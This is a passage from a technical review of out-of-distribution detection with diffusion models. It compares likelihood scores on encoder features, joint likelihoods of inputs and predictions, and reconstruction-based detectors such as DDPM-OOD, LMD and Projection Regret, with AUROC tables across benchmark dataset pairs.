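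| DINO | Self-supervised | 0.872 | 0.873 | – |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 0.638 | 0.666 | – |

With the ViT encoder, the likelihood does better than the classifier's confidence (0.894) and slightly better than the energy score (0.949), another common detector computed from the classifier's outputs. A version that also gives the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class reaches 0.964, the highest figure for that encoder. But ViT is the most favourable case, and the likelihood does worse than nearest neighbours on all five other supervised encoders.

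Ding and colleagues note that convolutional encoders (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT) give weaker results, and suggest that their longer feature vectors are harder to model. Vector length cannot explain the result for DeiT, which has the same architecture and 768 features as the ViT but scores 0.12 lower. The two encoders were trained differently, which evidently affects how well a density model on their features detects out-of-distribution inputs.

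Moving from pixels to features does not guarantee the right ranking. With MAE features, the diffusion model's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.414 on ImageNet-1K vs iNaturalist, so it again tends to be higher for out-of-distribution images. Nearest neighbours also fall below chance there, at 0.480, which suggests that the problem lies in the features and not the diffusion model. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, so its features may stay closer to pixel content than DINOv2's.

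In an ablation that isolates the density model's contribution, Ding and colleagues kept the DINOv2 features fixed and trained diffusion models with randomly chosen depths, learning rates and training lengths. Models with lower NLL on held-out ID features were also better detectors. Fitting pixels better had not improved Glow's detection.

### Smaller encoders and a failure on ImageNet-200

Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detectors. Each classifier was trained with labels on the ID dataset and supplied 512 features per image. The diffusion likelihood of these features reached 0.933 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.927 for nearest neighbours and 0.945 for ViM. It reached 0.865 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, well above the 0.521 that Heng and colleagues measured on pixels.

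The averages over OpenOOD's near-OOD and more distant (far-OOD) datasets are less favourable. The last column comes from a single Gaussian, fitted to the same features, that treats each feature as independent.

| ID dataset | OOD data | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.754 |
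| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.772 |

On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion likelihood barely detects out-of-distribution images. The features hold the necessary information, because a nearest-neighbour detector reaches 0.932 with them and even the crude Gaussian does better than the diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes or needed more training. The number of classes alone cannot be the obstacle, since Ding and colleagues succeeded with a thousand.

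Conditioning the diffusion model on the class made almost no difference on the CIFAR datasets and lowered the near-OOD figure on ImageNet-200 to 0.500. Class information helped more in a different score. Järve and colleagues measured the denoising loss at the highest noise level for each of the classifier's five most likely classes, then checked how clearly one class stood out. This score reached 0.809 and 0.857 on the two ImageNet-200 groups, but it is not a likelihood and it relies on the classifier's predictions.

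They also tried the density of the noise endpoint alone, without the divergence term. It did better than the full likelihood on ImageNet-200, at 0.591 and 0.711, and on both CIFAR-10 averages. After 59 epochs of training, it had begun to separate OOD features but the full likelihood had not, perhaps because a diffusion model learns the high noise levels first.

### How much of the work the encoder does

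A sceptic can reply that the encoder has already separated the data, so the recovery is weak evidence about diffusion models. A network trained to recognise objects may place house numbers far from animals and vehicles, and almost any measure of distance would then detect them.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. It compares two detectors on features from three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The first fits a single Gaussian with full covariance to all the ID features and measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. The second uses a small diffusion model to compare the squared score norm with the local curvature of the log-density, so it is diffusion-based but does not measure likelihood.

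With ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset and two near-OOD sets, the gap between the Gaussian and the diffusion score shrank as the encoder grew. From the smallest encoder to the largest, the Gaussian's average AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.887, and the diffusion score's rose from 0.614 to 0.882. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the two detectors scored 0.970 and 0.969 with the largest encoder. Barkley and colleagues found the same convergence with features from Qwen3 language models, where both detectors reached about 0.90 at recognising requests outside a known set of topics.

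In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) compared ODE likelihoods with nearest neighbours on three sets of features. CLIP is an encoder trained to match images with captions. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. Each cell lists the result for the diffusion likelihood first, then the result for nearest neighbours.

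| CIFAR-10 features from | vs SVHN | vs CIFAR-100 | vs corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.569 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

Nearest neighbours give the best result in seven of the nine comparisons. Each encoder also has its own weakness. DINOv2 features change little when an image is damaged, which helps with recognising objects but makes the damage hard for a density model to detect. Bhuyan partly solves this by converting each encoder's likelihood to a percentile among ID images and using the lowest percentile. This combination reaches at least 0.94 in all three columns.

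The method does less well when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. The likelihoods on SVHN then give AUROCs of 0.903 with CLIP, 0.642 with DINOv2 and 0.519 with ResNet-50, and the combination reaches only 0.806. With DINOv2 and ResNet-50, many SVHN images therefore get likelihoods as high as those of the training images. Testing only on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN would not reveal this weakness.

The objection goes too far if it means that any density model will work on good features. Järve and colleagues' Gaussian model scored 0.18 lower than their diffusion model on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, although both used the same features. Their other simple estimators did even worse there, including a kernel estimate at 0.596. That figure is oddly low, since a narrow kernel ranks inputs much as nearest-neighbour distance does, so the baselines may have been poorly matched to the features. Ding and colleagues' ablation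 is cleaner evidence that the fit of the density matters.

Results with flows complicate that finding. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a Glow flow on ResNet-18 features and reached an AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN at the start of training. After 999 more epochs it had fallen to 0.844. The decline began well before the loss on held-out ID features started to rise, so for a time the flow's fit to the ID data improved while its detection of SVHN got worse. The likelihood of the SVHN features also rose during training, as Nalisnick and colleagues had seen on pixels. This study differs from the one behind the previous finding in encoder, density model and OOD data, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

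These experiments are evidence that a diffusion likelihood can rank ID data above OOD data in a suitable space, so the failure on pixels is not inherent in the formula. But they give little reason to prefer it to a distance, and the likelihood on pixels remains as unreliable as before.

### Labels and pretraining data

Papers call a detector label-free if it is fitted without labels, but its encoder may still have been trained with them. The ViT behind Ding and colleagues' result of 0.952 was trained on labelled ImageNet images, and Järve and colleagues' ResNet-18 was trained to classify the ID dataset. DINOv2 was trained without labels, but on 142 million images, which may include some much like those in the OOD test sets. In that case, the encoder has been trained on similar images even though the density model has not.

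A test on tissue slides shows how much the pretraining images matter. Ding and colleagues treated slides without tumours as ID and slides with tumours as OOD. The diffusion likelihood scored 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on a large collection of pathology images, 0.815 with a smaller pathology encoder, and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained only on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884, 0.853 and 0.608 with the same three encoders. For specialised images, the choice of detector therefore matters little without a suitable encoder.

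The theoretical argument for likelihood does not remove this dependence. Likelihood is the best detector if OOD features are uniformly distributed, but an encoder's training does not ensure that they are.

### Scoring an input together with a prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, change the variable in another way. They study networks that predict physical quantities, such as the later state of a fluid from its initial state. Their diffusion model trains on pairs of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and correct outputs $\mathbf{y}$. At test time they pair a new input with the prediction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ of a separate regression network and compute the joint likelihood through the ODE:

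$$\log p(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) = \log p(\mathbf{x}) + \log p(\hat{\mathbf{y}} \mid \mathbf{x})$$

The first term is low when the input is unfamiliar, and the second is low when the prediction does not fit the input, even if the input is familiar.

They motivate the score with an approximate bound. If the regression network's average error on the training distribution is $\varepsilon$, then for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with high probability,

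$$\log(\text{error}) \le \alpha \log \varepsilon - \log p(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \text{a small term}$$

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which implies that at most a fraction $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$ of pairs from the training distribution have errors above $\varepsilon^\alpha$. It then assumes that the density never exceeds 1, so including the likelihood term only loosens the Markov bound. The resulting bound therefore does not show that errors grow as likelihood falls, and it applies only to pairs from the training distribution. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

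The AUROC in these experiments is the probability that a prediction with a large error receives a lower joint likelihood than one with a small error. For the regression tasks, "large" means above the 95th percentile of errors on a small sample from the training distribution.

| Task | Change at test time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | Wider range of initial waves | 0.936 |
| Fluid flow, one training family | Five other families of flow | 0.999 |
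| Fluid flow, three training families | Three other families of flow | 0.992 |
| Humidity 12 hours ahead, South America | Australia and Oceania, Africa, Asia | 0.992 |
| Brain tumour outlines | Other tumour grade, scan type and viewing angle | 0.808 |

The joint likelihood averages 0.945. Four other diffusion-based scores, computed on the same joint distribution, average between 0.906 and 0.927, though some of them do better on the wave and humidity tasks. In a matched comparison on the wave task, the joint likelihood scored 0.955, beating two methods that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the regression network, which scored 0.816 and 0.642.

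Including the prediction matters more than the choice of score. In the experiment with three training families, the regression network never learned to predict one family, sine waves, well. Yet the input likelihood was highest for this family. A threshold on the input likelihood correctly classified the network's error as large or small in only 40% of cases, compared with 95% for the joint likelihood, which includes the prediction. However, Raonić and colleagues set the joint threshold using only the two families that the network handled well, so they used some knowledge of where it failed.

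This example shows why the experiment is closer to deciding when to abstain than to testing on a pair of datasets. The sine-wave flows belong to the training distribution, so an ordinary OOD benchmark would count rejecting them as a mistake, but someone deciding whether to rely on the forecast would want them rejected. That person would also want to keep an accurate prediction for an unfamiliar input, which the benchmark would count as a mistake too.

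The method can also estimate the size of an error, given about 64 test cases with known correct answers. Raonić and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating error to log-likelihood. The curve predicted an error of 0.21 for one unfamiliar wave, where the true error was 0.227, but 0.578 for one sine-wave flow, where the true error was 0.451. Likelihoods are comparable only within one regression network. On the wave task, one architecture had both higher likelihoods and larger errors than two others.

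The joint likelihood is still computed on raw images and physical fields, so it can inherit the preference for simple data. Raonić and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the classifier's predicted label to each image as a fourth channel. When every pixel of that channel held the same label, SVHN again received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. They then drew each pixel's label at random from the classifier's probabilities, so that an uncertain prediction produced a noisy channel. SVHN's advantage disappeared, but the two distributions still overlapped. The distributions separated more clearly when the researchers kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly, or only those it labelled with at least 90% confidence. The first filter requires the true labels, and the researchers applied both filters only to CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison easier than it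 would be in use. The noisy channel also makes the likelihood depend on the classifier's confidence, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier rather than the diffusion model.

The tumour task had the same problem in its outputs. Most pixels in a correct outline are blank, and the simplest possible prediction is that there is no tumour. The diffusion model trained on unaltered scans assigned many of its highest likelihoods to predictions that missed the tumour entirely. Low likelihood became a useful sign of error only after Raonić and colleagues replaced the background with faint noise during training.

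## Experiments on reconstruction after partial noising

A diffusion model can also score an image without computing a likelihood. The detector damages the image, usually by adding noise, uses the model to repair it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles should repair such photographs well but turn a photograph of a house number into something else.

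Reconstruction-based detectors separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly when they compare images using neural network features, but comparing pixel values usually reverses the ranking, as happens with likelihood.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

The idea comes from autoencoders, networks trained to output their own input. An unrestricted autoencoder could learn to copy and so reproduce every image equally well. As *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) explains, designers usually prevent this with a bottleneck, an internal layer with far fewer values than the input. The network then has to rely on regularities in its training data, so it should be worse at reconstructing images that lack them.

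The right bottleneck size is hard to find, because a model reconstructs even ID images poorly if the bottleneck is too narrow and reconstructs OOD images well if it is too wide. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found no setting that suited every pair of datasets, so a designer without OOD examples cannot choose one. Shrinking the bottleneck of a plain autoencoder raised its AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST from 0.750 to 0.951, but lowered it on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.994 to 0.988 and left CIFAR-10 vs SVHN at about 0.03. For an autoencoder with a memory of stored patterns, one change of settings raised AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST from 0.569 to 0.915 but lowered it on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.986 to 0.893.

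Even a narrow bottleneck does not guarantee that an autoencoder will reconstruct anomalies poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code, for example, can reproduce every point on a plane, however far the point is from the normal data.

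Dieleman (2022), in *Diffusion models are autoencoders*, points out that a diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder whose bottleneck is the added noise rather than a part of the network. As the noise increases, less information about the image survives. The user sets the noise level at test time, so one trained model provides many bottlenecks.

Noise hides small features before large ones, although it affects every pixel independently. Dieleman attributes this to a network's ability to average over all the pixels in a feature. Averaging 400 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 20, while averaging four only halves it.

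Suppose a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is given a CIFAR-10 photograph to reconstruct, using the thousand noise levels that Graham and colleagues used. At level 100, their schedule multiplies the image by about 0.89 before adding noise. The shapes are still visible and the model mainly has to restore detail, but its output already starts to look different from the photograph. At level 400, the multiplier is about 0.36. The model fills the gaps with what it learned from house numbers, and its output has almost no resemblance to the photograph. If the input were a real house number, the model would still produce a recognisable reconstruction from levels 500 to 600. Above about level 700, where the multiplier is below 0.07, the model generates a new house number that bears little resemblance to the input, whether that was a photograph or a house number.

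Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured this change on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using a model trained on ImageNet. Low noise altered only details, such as a leopard's eyes. About halfway through the schedule, the class of the image changed abruptly, although some details survived. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. Strong enough noise therefore turns even ID images into something else, so a detector has to compare each reconstruction error with the usual ID error at the same noise level.

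### Reconstructing from a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues avoid choosing one bottleneck by using many. Their method, known as DDPM-OOD, works as follows:

1. Train a DDPM on ID images.
2. Add noise to the test image at 100 evenly spaced levels, from slight noise to almost pure noise.
3. Run the reverse process from each noisy copy to a clean image. A fast sampler covers the whole schedule in 100 steps instead of 1,000, so the 100 reconstructions take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 network evaluations.
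4. Compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways, by mean squared error and by LPIPS. LPIPS passes both images through a separately trained network, here the image classifier AlexNet, and measures how much their features differ.
5. Standardise each of the 200 distances by subtracting its mean over held-out ID images and dividing by its standard deviation over them.
6. Average the 200 results. A high average marks the image as OOD.

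If $d_m$ is one of the two distances, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ the reconstruction from level $t$, and $\mu_{m,t}$ and $s_{m,t}$ the ID mean and standard deviation, the detection score is

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{t}\sum_{m}\frac{d_m(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t)-\mu_{m,t}}{s_{m,t}}$$

Standardising requires only ID data and stops the high noise levels, where every error is large, from dominating the sum. Graham and colleagues also tried feeding the 200 distances to two standard outlier detectors, but the plain average did at least as well on every pair. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the average reached 0.685, while the detectors reached 0.558 and 0.568.

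The experiments used four in-distribution (ID) datasets in 15 pairs of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The OOD data included upside-down and mirrored copies of each ID dataset. The table compares the reconstruction method with Glow's likelihood, a plain autoencoder, and Density of States Estimation, which tests for unusual combinations of Glow's likelihood and its two component terms.

| Pair | Glow likelihood | Density of States | Autoencoder | DDPM-OOD |
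|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.085 | 0.981 | 0.750 | 0.974 |
| FashionMNIST vs upside-down | 0.555 | 0.671 | 0.590 | 0.886 |
| FashionMNIST vs mirrored | 0.511 | 0.553 | 0.504 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.061 | 0.964 | 0.032 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.753 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 vs upside-down | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 vs mirrored | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.505 |
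| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.674 | 0.849 | 0.421 | 0.990 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.059 | 0.994 | 0.027 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs upside-down | 0.579 | 0.696 | 0.532 | 0.933 |
| CelebA vs mirrored | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| SVHN vs upside-down | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.582 |
| SVHN vs mirrored | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.616 |

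DDPM-OOD beats Density of States on 13 of the 15 pairs and does well on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in both directions. Its weakest result between two different datasets is on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the plain autoencoder does better.

The near-chance results on mirrored photographs are not really failures, because a mirrored face is still an ordinary face. Mirrored digits do look wrong to a person, so the 0.616 on SVHN is more of a weakness, although it is well above the other three methods' results. The results for upside-down images also depend on how regular the ID data are. Faces in CelebA are always upright and centred, and the detector reaches 0.933 there, compared with 0.632 for the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs.

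### Fewer reconstructions

Many of the 5,050 evaluations are unnecessary on most pairs. Graham and colleagues thinned out the starting levels evenly:

| Reconstructions | Network evaluations | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.685 |
| 25 | 1,225 | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.662 |
| 13 | 637 | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.639 |
| 4 | 196 | 0.822 | 0.952 | 0.564 |
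| 2 | 66 | 0.390 | 0.918 | 0.465 |

Across all 15 pairs, the average AUROC falls by less than 0.006 with 25 reconstructions and by about 0.015 with 13. The reconstructions can also run in parallel, so the waiting time depends on the longest chain, which has 100 steps. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical images, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

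They suggest that reconstructions from the highest noise levels add little because they barely depend on the input. This holds for some pairs but not for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where leaving out all starting levels above 400 lowers the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.505. At such levels, the detector is in effect comparing a face with random CIFAR-10-like pictures, and faces may differ from these more than actual CIFAR-10 photographs do. On SVHN vs upside-down SVHN, the same change raises the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.636. The choice of noise levels therefore still favours some kinds of OOD data, although averaging over all levels makes this choice less important.

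### Masking and inpainting

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduce Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), which divides the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard and hides half of the squares. A diffusion model then fills in the hidden squares without extra training. It starts from pure noise, and at every denoising step the algorithm overwrites the visible squares with the original image at the matching noise level, so the model has to generate hidden squares that fit their surroundings.

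Because the filling-in is random, LMD repeats it ten times and takes the median LPIPS distance from the original. It swaps the hidden and visible squares with each attempt so that no part of the image always stays visible. At a thousand denoising steps per attempt, scoring an image takes around 10,000 network evaluations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time use.

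They tested 12 pairs and compared LMD with several detectors, including the diffusion model's own likelihood. Another detector, called "pretrained features" below, uses no diffusion model and measures an image's Mahalanobis distance from the ID data in the feature space of SimCLRv2, an encoder trained without labels on other images. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Pair | Diffusion likelihood | Pretrained features | LMD |
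|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.180 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.806 | 0.607 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.193 | 0.776 | 0.985 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.914 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.172 | 0.647 | 0.992 |
| KMNIST vs MNIST | 0.152 | 0.582 | 0.978 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.581 | 0.821 | 0.907 |

LMD corrects every pair in the table that likelihood ranks the wrong way round, but it does worse than likelihood when SVHN is the ID dataset. Hiding half of a small house number can remove the digit, and the model may then fill in a different one, so some ID images receive large distances.

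The shape of the mask matters little on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where six masks all scored between 0.978 and 0.992. On MNIST vs KMNIST, a single square over the centre scored below 0.5 because it hides most of a digit, leaving too little to restore it from. A finer 16 × 16 checkerboard scored 0.997 on that pair. Large masks can work when the ID images are very regular. For a model trained on 256 × 256 face photographs, with ImageNet as the OOD set, the central square did slightly better than the 8 × 8 checkerboard, which scored 0.991 from one attempt on 100 images of each kind.

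Liu and colleagues also replaced the masks with noise at level 500 of 1,000 and kept everything else the same. With noise, the method scored 0.976 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, 0.600 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.941 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. Noise and masks therefore perform almost equally well on the first two pairs, and neither separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well.

### Projecting twice to remove the background

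In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute the weak results on CIFAR-100 to image backgrounds. CIFAR-100 photographs have much the same kinds of background as CIFAR-10 photographs, and the background may fill most of the picture. When a model trained on churches reconstructs a noised photograph of a bridge, it turns the bridge into a church but keeps the sky and ground similar. The total distance between the original and the reconstruction can then be smaller than for a real church whose background is hard to reproduce.

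Their remedy is to estimate the error due to the background and subtract it. They call one round of noising and denoising a projection, written $\Pi_t$ for noise level $t$. At a middle level, a projection should turn the object into something ID and leave the background roughly as it was. Projecting the result again should then change only the background, because the object is already ID. With $\mathbf{x}' = \Pi_a(\mathbf{x})$ for the first projected image, the detection score is

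$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\mathbf{x},\,\Pi_b(\mathbf{x}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(\mathbf{x}',\,\Pi_b(\mathbf{x}'))\big]$$

where $d$ is LPIPS. The first term contains the change in the object and the background, the second mostly the change in the background. For an ID image the two terms should nearly cancel.

Projections come from a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and is trained to map a noisy image to the clean end of its ODE path in one network evaluation. Choi, Lee and colleagues chose the noise levels without OOD data by using rotated ID images in place of OOD ones, then summed the score over several pairs of levels around the best pair. The table shows how much each part of the method contributes when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset. LSUN contains photographs of scenes. The LMD figures come from a version of LMD that also uses the consistency model.

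| Detection score | vs SVHN | vs CIFAR-100 | vs LSUN | vs ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.979 | 0.620 | 0.734 | 0.686 |
| One projection | 0.966 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Subtracting the second projection | 0.986 | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Summing over eight pairs of levels | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

The subtraction accounts for most of the improvement, and the largest gain is on CIFAR-100, as the background explanation predicts. The middle two rows use noise levels chosen for their performance on CIFAR-100, so they slightly overstate the method's performance there, but the last row does not depend on that choice.

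A test with coloured digits isolates the effect better, because the OOD images had the same background colours as the ID images and differed only in the digit. *Projection Regret* reached 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier method that used labels. The method was less successful with more varied ID data, reaching only 0.577 with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset.

Each projection takes only one evaluation, but the method is still not fast because both averages need many noise samples. For CIFAR-10, the published procedure makes 840 projections for each of the eight pairs of levels, or 6,720 in total. A reduced version with 880 projections performs almost as well, scoring 0.990 on SVHN and 0.761 on CIFAR-100.

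### How much of the signal comes from the distance measure

All three detectors use LPIPS, and their performance on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN depends on it. The table gives AUROCs for this pair with different distance measures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern without a trained network.

| Detector | Squared error | SSIM | LPIPS | Another network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
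| DDPM-OOD | 0.402 | – | 0.985 | – |
| LMD | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.992 | 0.970 (SimCLRv2) |
| Projection Regret | – | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.917 (the consistency model) |

Choi, Lee and colleagues also found that squared error after a single projection is lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. So on this pair, reconstruction fails in the same way as likelihood when the detector compares pixels.

LPIPS uses information from outside the ID dataset. According to *DiffSim* (2024), such metrics take features from networks such as AlexNet, and LPIPS tunes them further on data about human perception. AlexNet learned its features from labelled ImageNet photographs, so a detector that uses AlexNet relies on outside labels, as do many detectors that model an encoder's features.

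LPIPS also helps with other models and datasets. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a VAE detected OOD images better with LPIPS than with squared error. *Unsupervised Fingerphoto Presentation Attack Detection With Diffusion Models* (2024) used a DDPM trained on photographs of real fingers to detect fakes. When the threshold is set to let through 10% of silicone fakes, the detector wrongly rejects 14.1% of real fingers with squared error and 6.3% with LPIPS.

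In the experiments of Graham and colleagues, the LPIPS results depend on what the diffusion model was trained on, not only on AlexNet. LPIPS alone scores 0.985 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.923 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, so the OOD dataset tends to have the larger distances in both directions. If LPIPS only responded to some fixed difference between photographs and house numbers, it would rank the two datasets in the same order under both models. Squared error scores 0.402 and 0.973, which means that CIFAR-10 tends to have the larger errors under both models. The diffusion model therefore provides information about which dataset it was trained on, and the choice of distance determines whether the score reflects it.

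The 0.917 in the table comes from the consistency model's own internal features, which suggests that a separate network is helpful but not essential. On LSUN these features do better than LPIPS, at 0.865 against 0.837. This control is imperfect, because LPIPS can serve as a consistency model's training loss and so may have shaped the features.

LPIPS does worse than squared error on some dataset pairs. In DDPM-OOD, it scores 0.505 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where squared error scores 0.703, and 0.875 on SVHN vs CelebA, where squared error scores 0.997. Averaged over the 15 pairs, squared error scores 0.717, LPIPS 0.748, and the two together 0.795. Density of States, a corrected flow that uses neither a diffusion model nor AlexNet, averages 0.718, so DDPM-OOD with squared error alone would have no advantage over it on this benchmark.

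For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the features matter more than the reconstruction. Comparing the original and inpainted images with SimCLRv2 instead of LPIPS raises LMD's score from 0.607 to 0.713, but the SimCLRv2 detector without a diffusion model reaches 0.806. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds the noise to a network's features, so the diffusion model doesn't have to reconstruct pixels.

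Javid and colleagues object more generally that reconstruction error measures only the size of the difference between an input and its reconstruction. It omits how the model responds to small changes in the input, and a better distance measure would not recover that information.

### What a pair of datasets can test

LMD's AUROC of 0.155 with squared error on a single pair of datasets is enough to show that a diffusion model does not always reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones. A high AUROC cannot establish that it always does, since a detector that merely flagged simple images would also do well on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

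CIFAR-10 vs SVHN also no longer separates good detectors from better ones. DDPM-OOD, LMD and *Projection Regret* all score between 0.979 and 0.993 on it, yet LMD scores 0.607 and *Projection Regret* 0.775 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. That comparison depends on what counts as OOD, because Choi, Lee and colleagues removed categories that overlap with the ID data, while Liu and colleagues used the full CIFAR-100 test set. The full set includes buses and pickup trucks, which a CIFAR-10 model might reasonably score as in-distribution because they resemble the vehicles in its training data.

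Published pairs can also influence a detector's design. Liu and colleagues compared masks and distances on pairs that also appear in their main results. Choosing the checkerboard mask hardly matters at an AUROC of 0.992, but the method works with LPIPS and fails with squared error. A designer with only CIFAR-10 could not discover this directly. Rotated ID images, as in *Projection Regret*, offer a substitute, although a setting that detects rotation may not suit other kinds of change.

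Datasets built for different purposes differ in source, framing and resolution as well as in subject. Images of the same place before and after an event provide a closer comparison.

### Cheaper reconstructions of satellite images

*Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) tests two reconstruction scores that take much less computation. One of them, one-step denoising, adds noise at a single level and passes the image through the network once. The result is blurrier than a full reconstruction, and the detector averages the error over several noise samples. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a similar single pass to recognise unfamiliar states and actions while a control system learns from recorded data. It sets its thresholds at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

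The second score, ODEED (ODE Encoding Decoding), uses no random noise. It follows the probability-flow ODE from the image to an intermediate noise level and back. With 20 solver steps in each direction and two network evaluations per step, this takes about 80 evaluations.

ODEED has no information bottleneck. If the ODE were solved exactly, it would reconstruct any image perfectly, familiar or not. The reconstruction error comes from the solver's finite steps, so it should be largest where the learned score changes abruptly along the path. Le Bellier and Audebert argue that a deterministic path represents the learned distribution better than random paths do, but the out-of-distribution score also depends on the number of steps, and smaller steps should shrink the error for every image.

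A preliminary test used a diffusion model trained on cloud-free images to detect cloudy ones. One-step denoising with squared error scored 0.851, slightly below the 0.883 of a detector that only measured average brightness. However, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the clear images, the diffusion score missed 29% of the cloudy ones, while brightness missed 42%.

The main experiments used images of Germany and Louisiana from before and after floods. Le Bellier and Audebert trained one diffusion model per region on pre-flood images only and set three tasks: distinguishing post-flood from pre-flood images, images with visibly flooded roads or buildings from all others, and one region from the other. The nearest-neighbour detector in the last column uses features from a network trained on labelled images to outline roads and buildings.

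| Task and ID region | One-step, squared error | One-step, LPIPS | ODEED, squared error | ODEED, LPIPS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flood, Germany | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Post-flood, Louisiana | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Visible flood, Germany | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 | 0.701 |
| Visible flood, Louisiana | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 | 0.543 |
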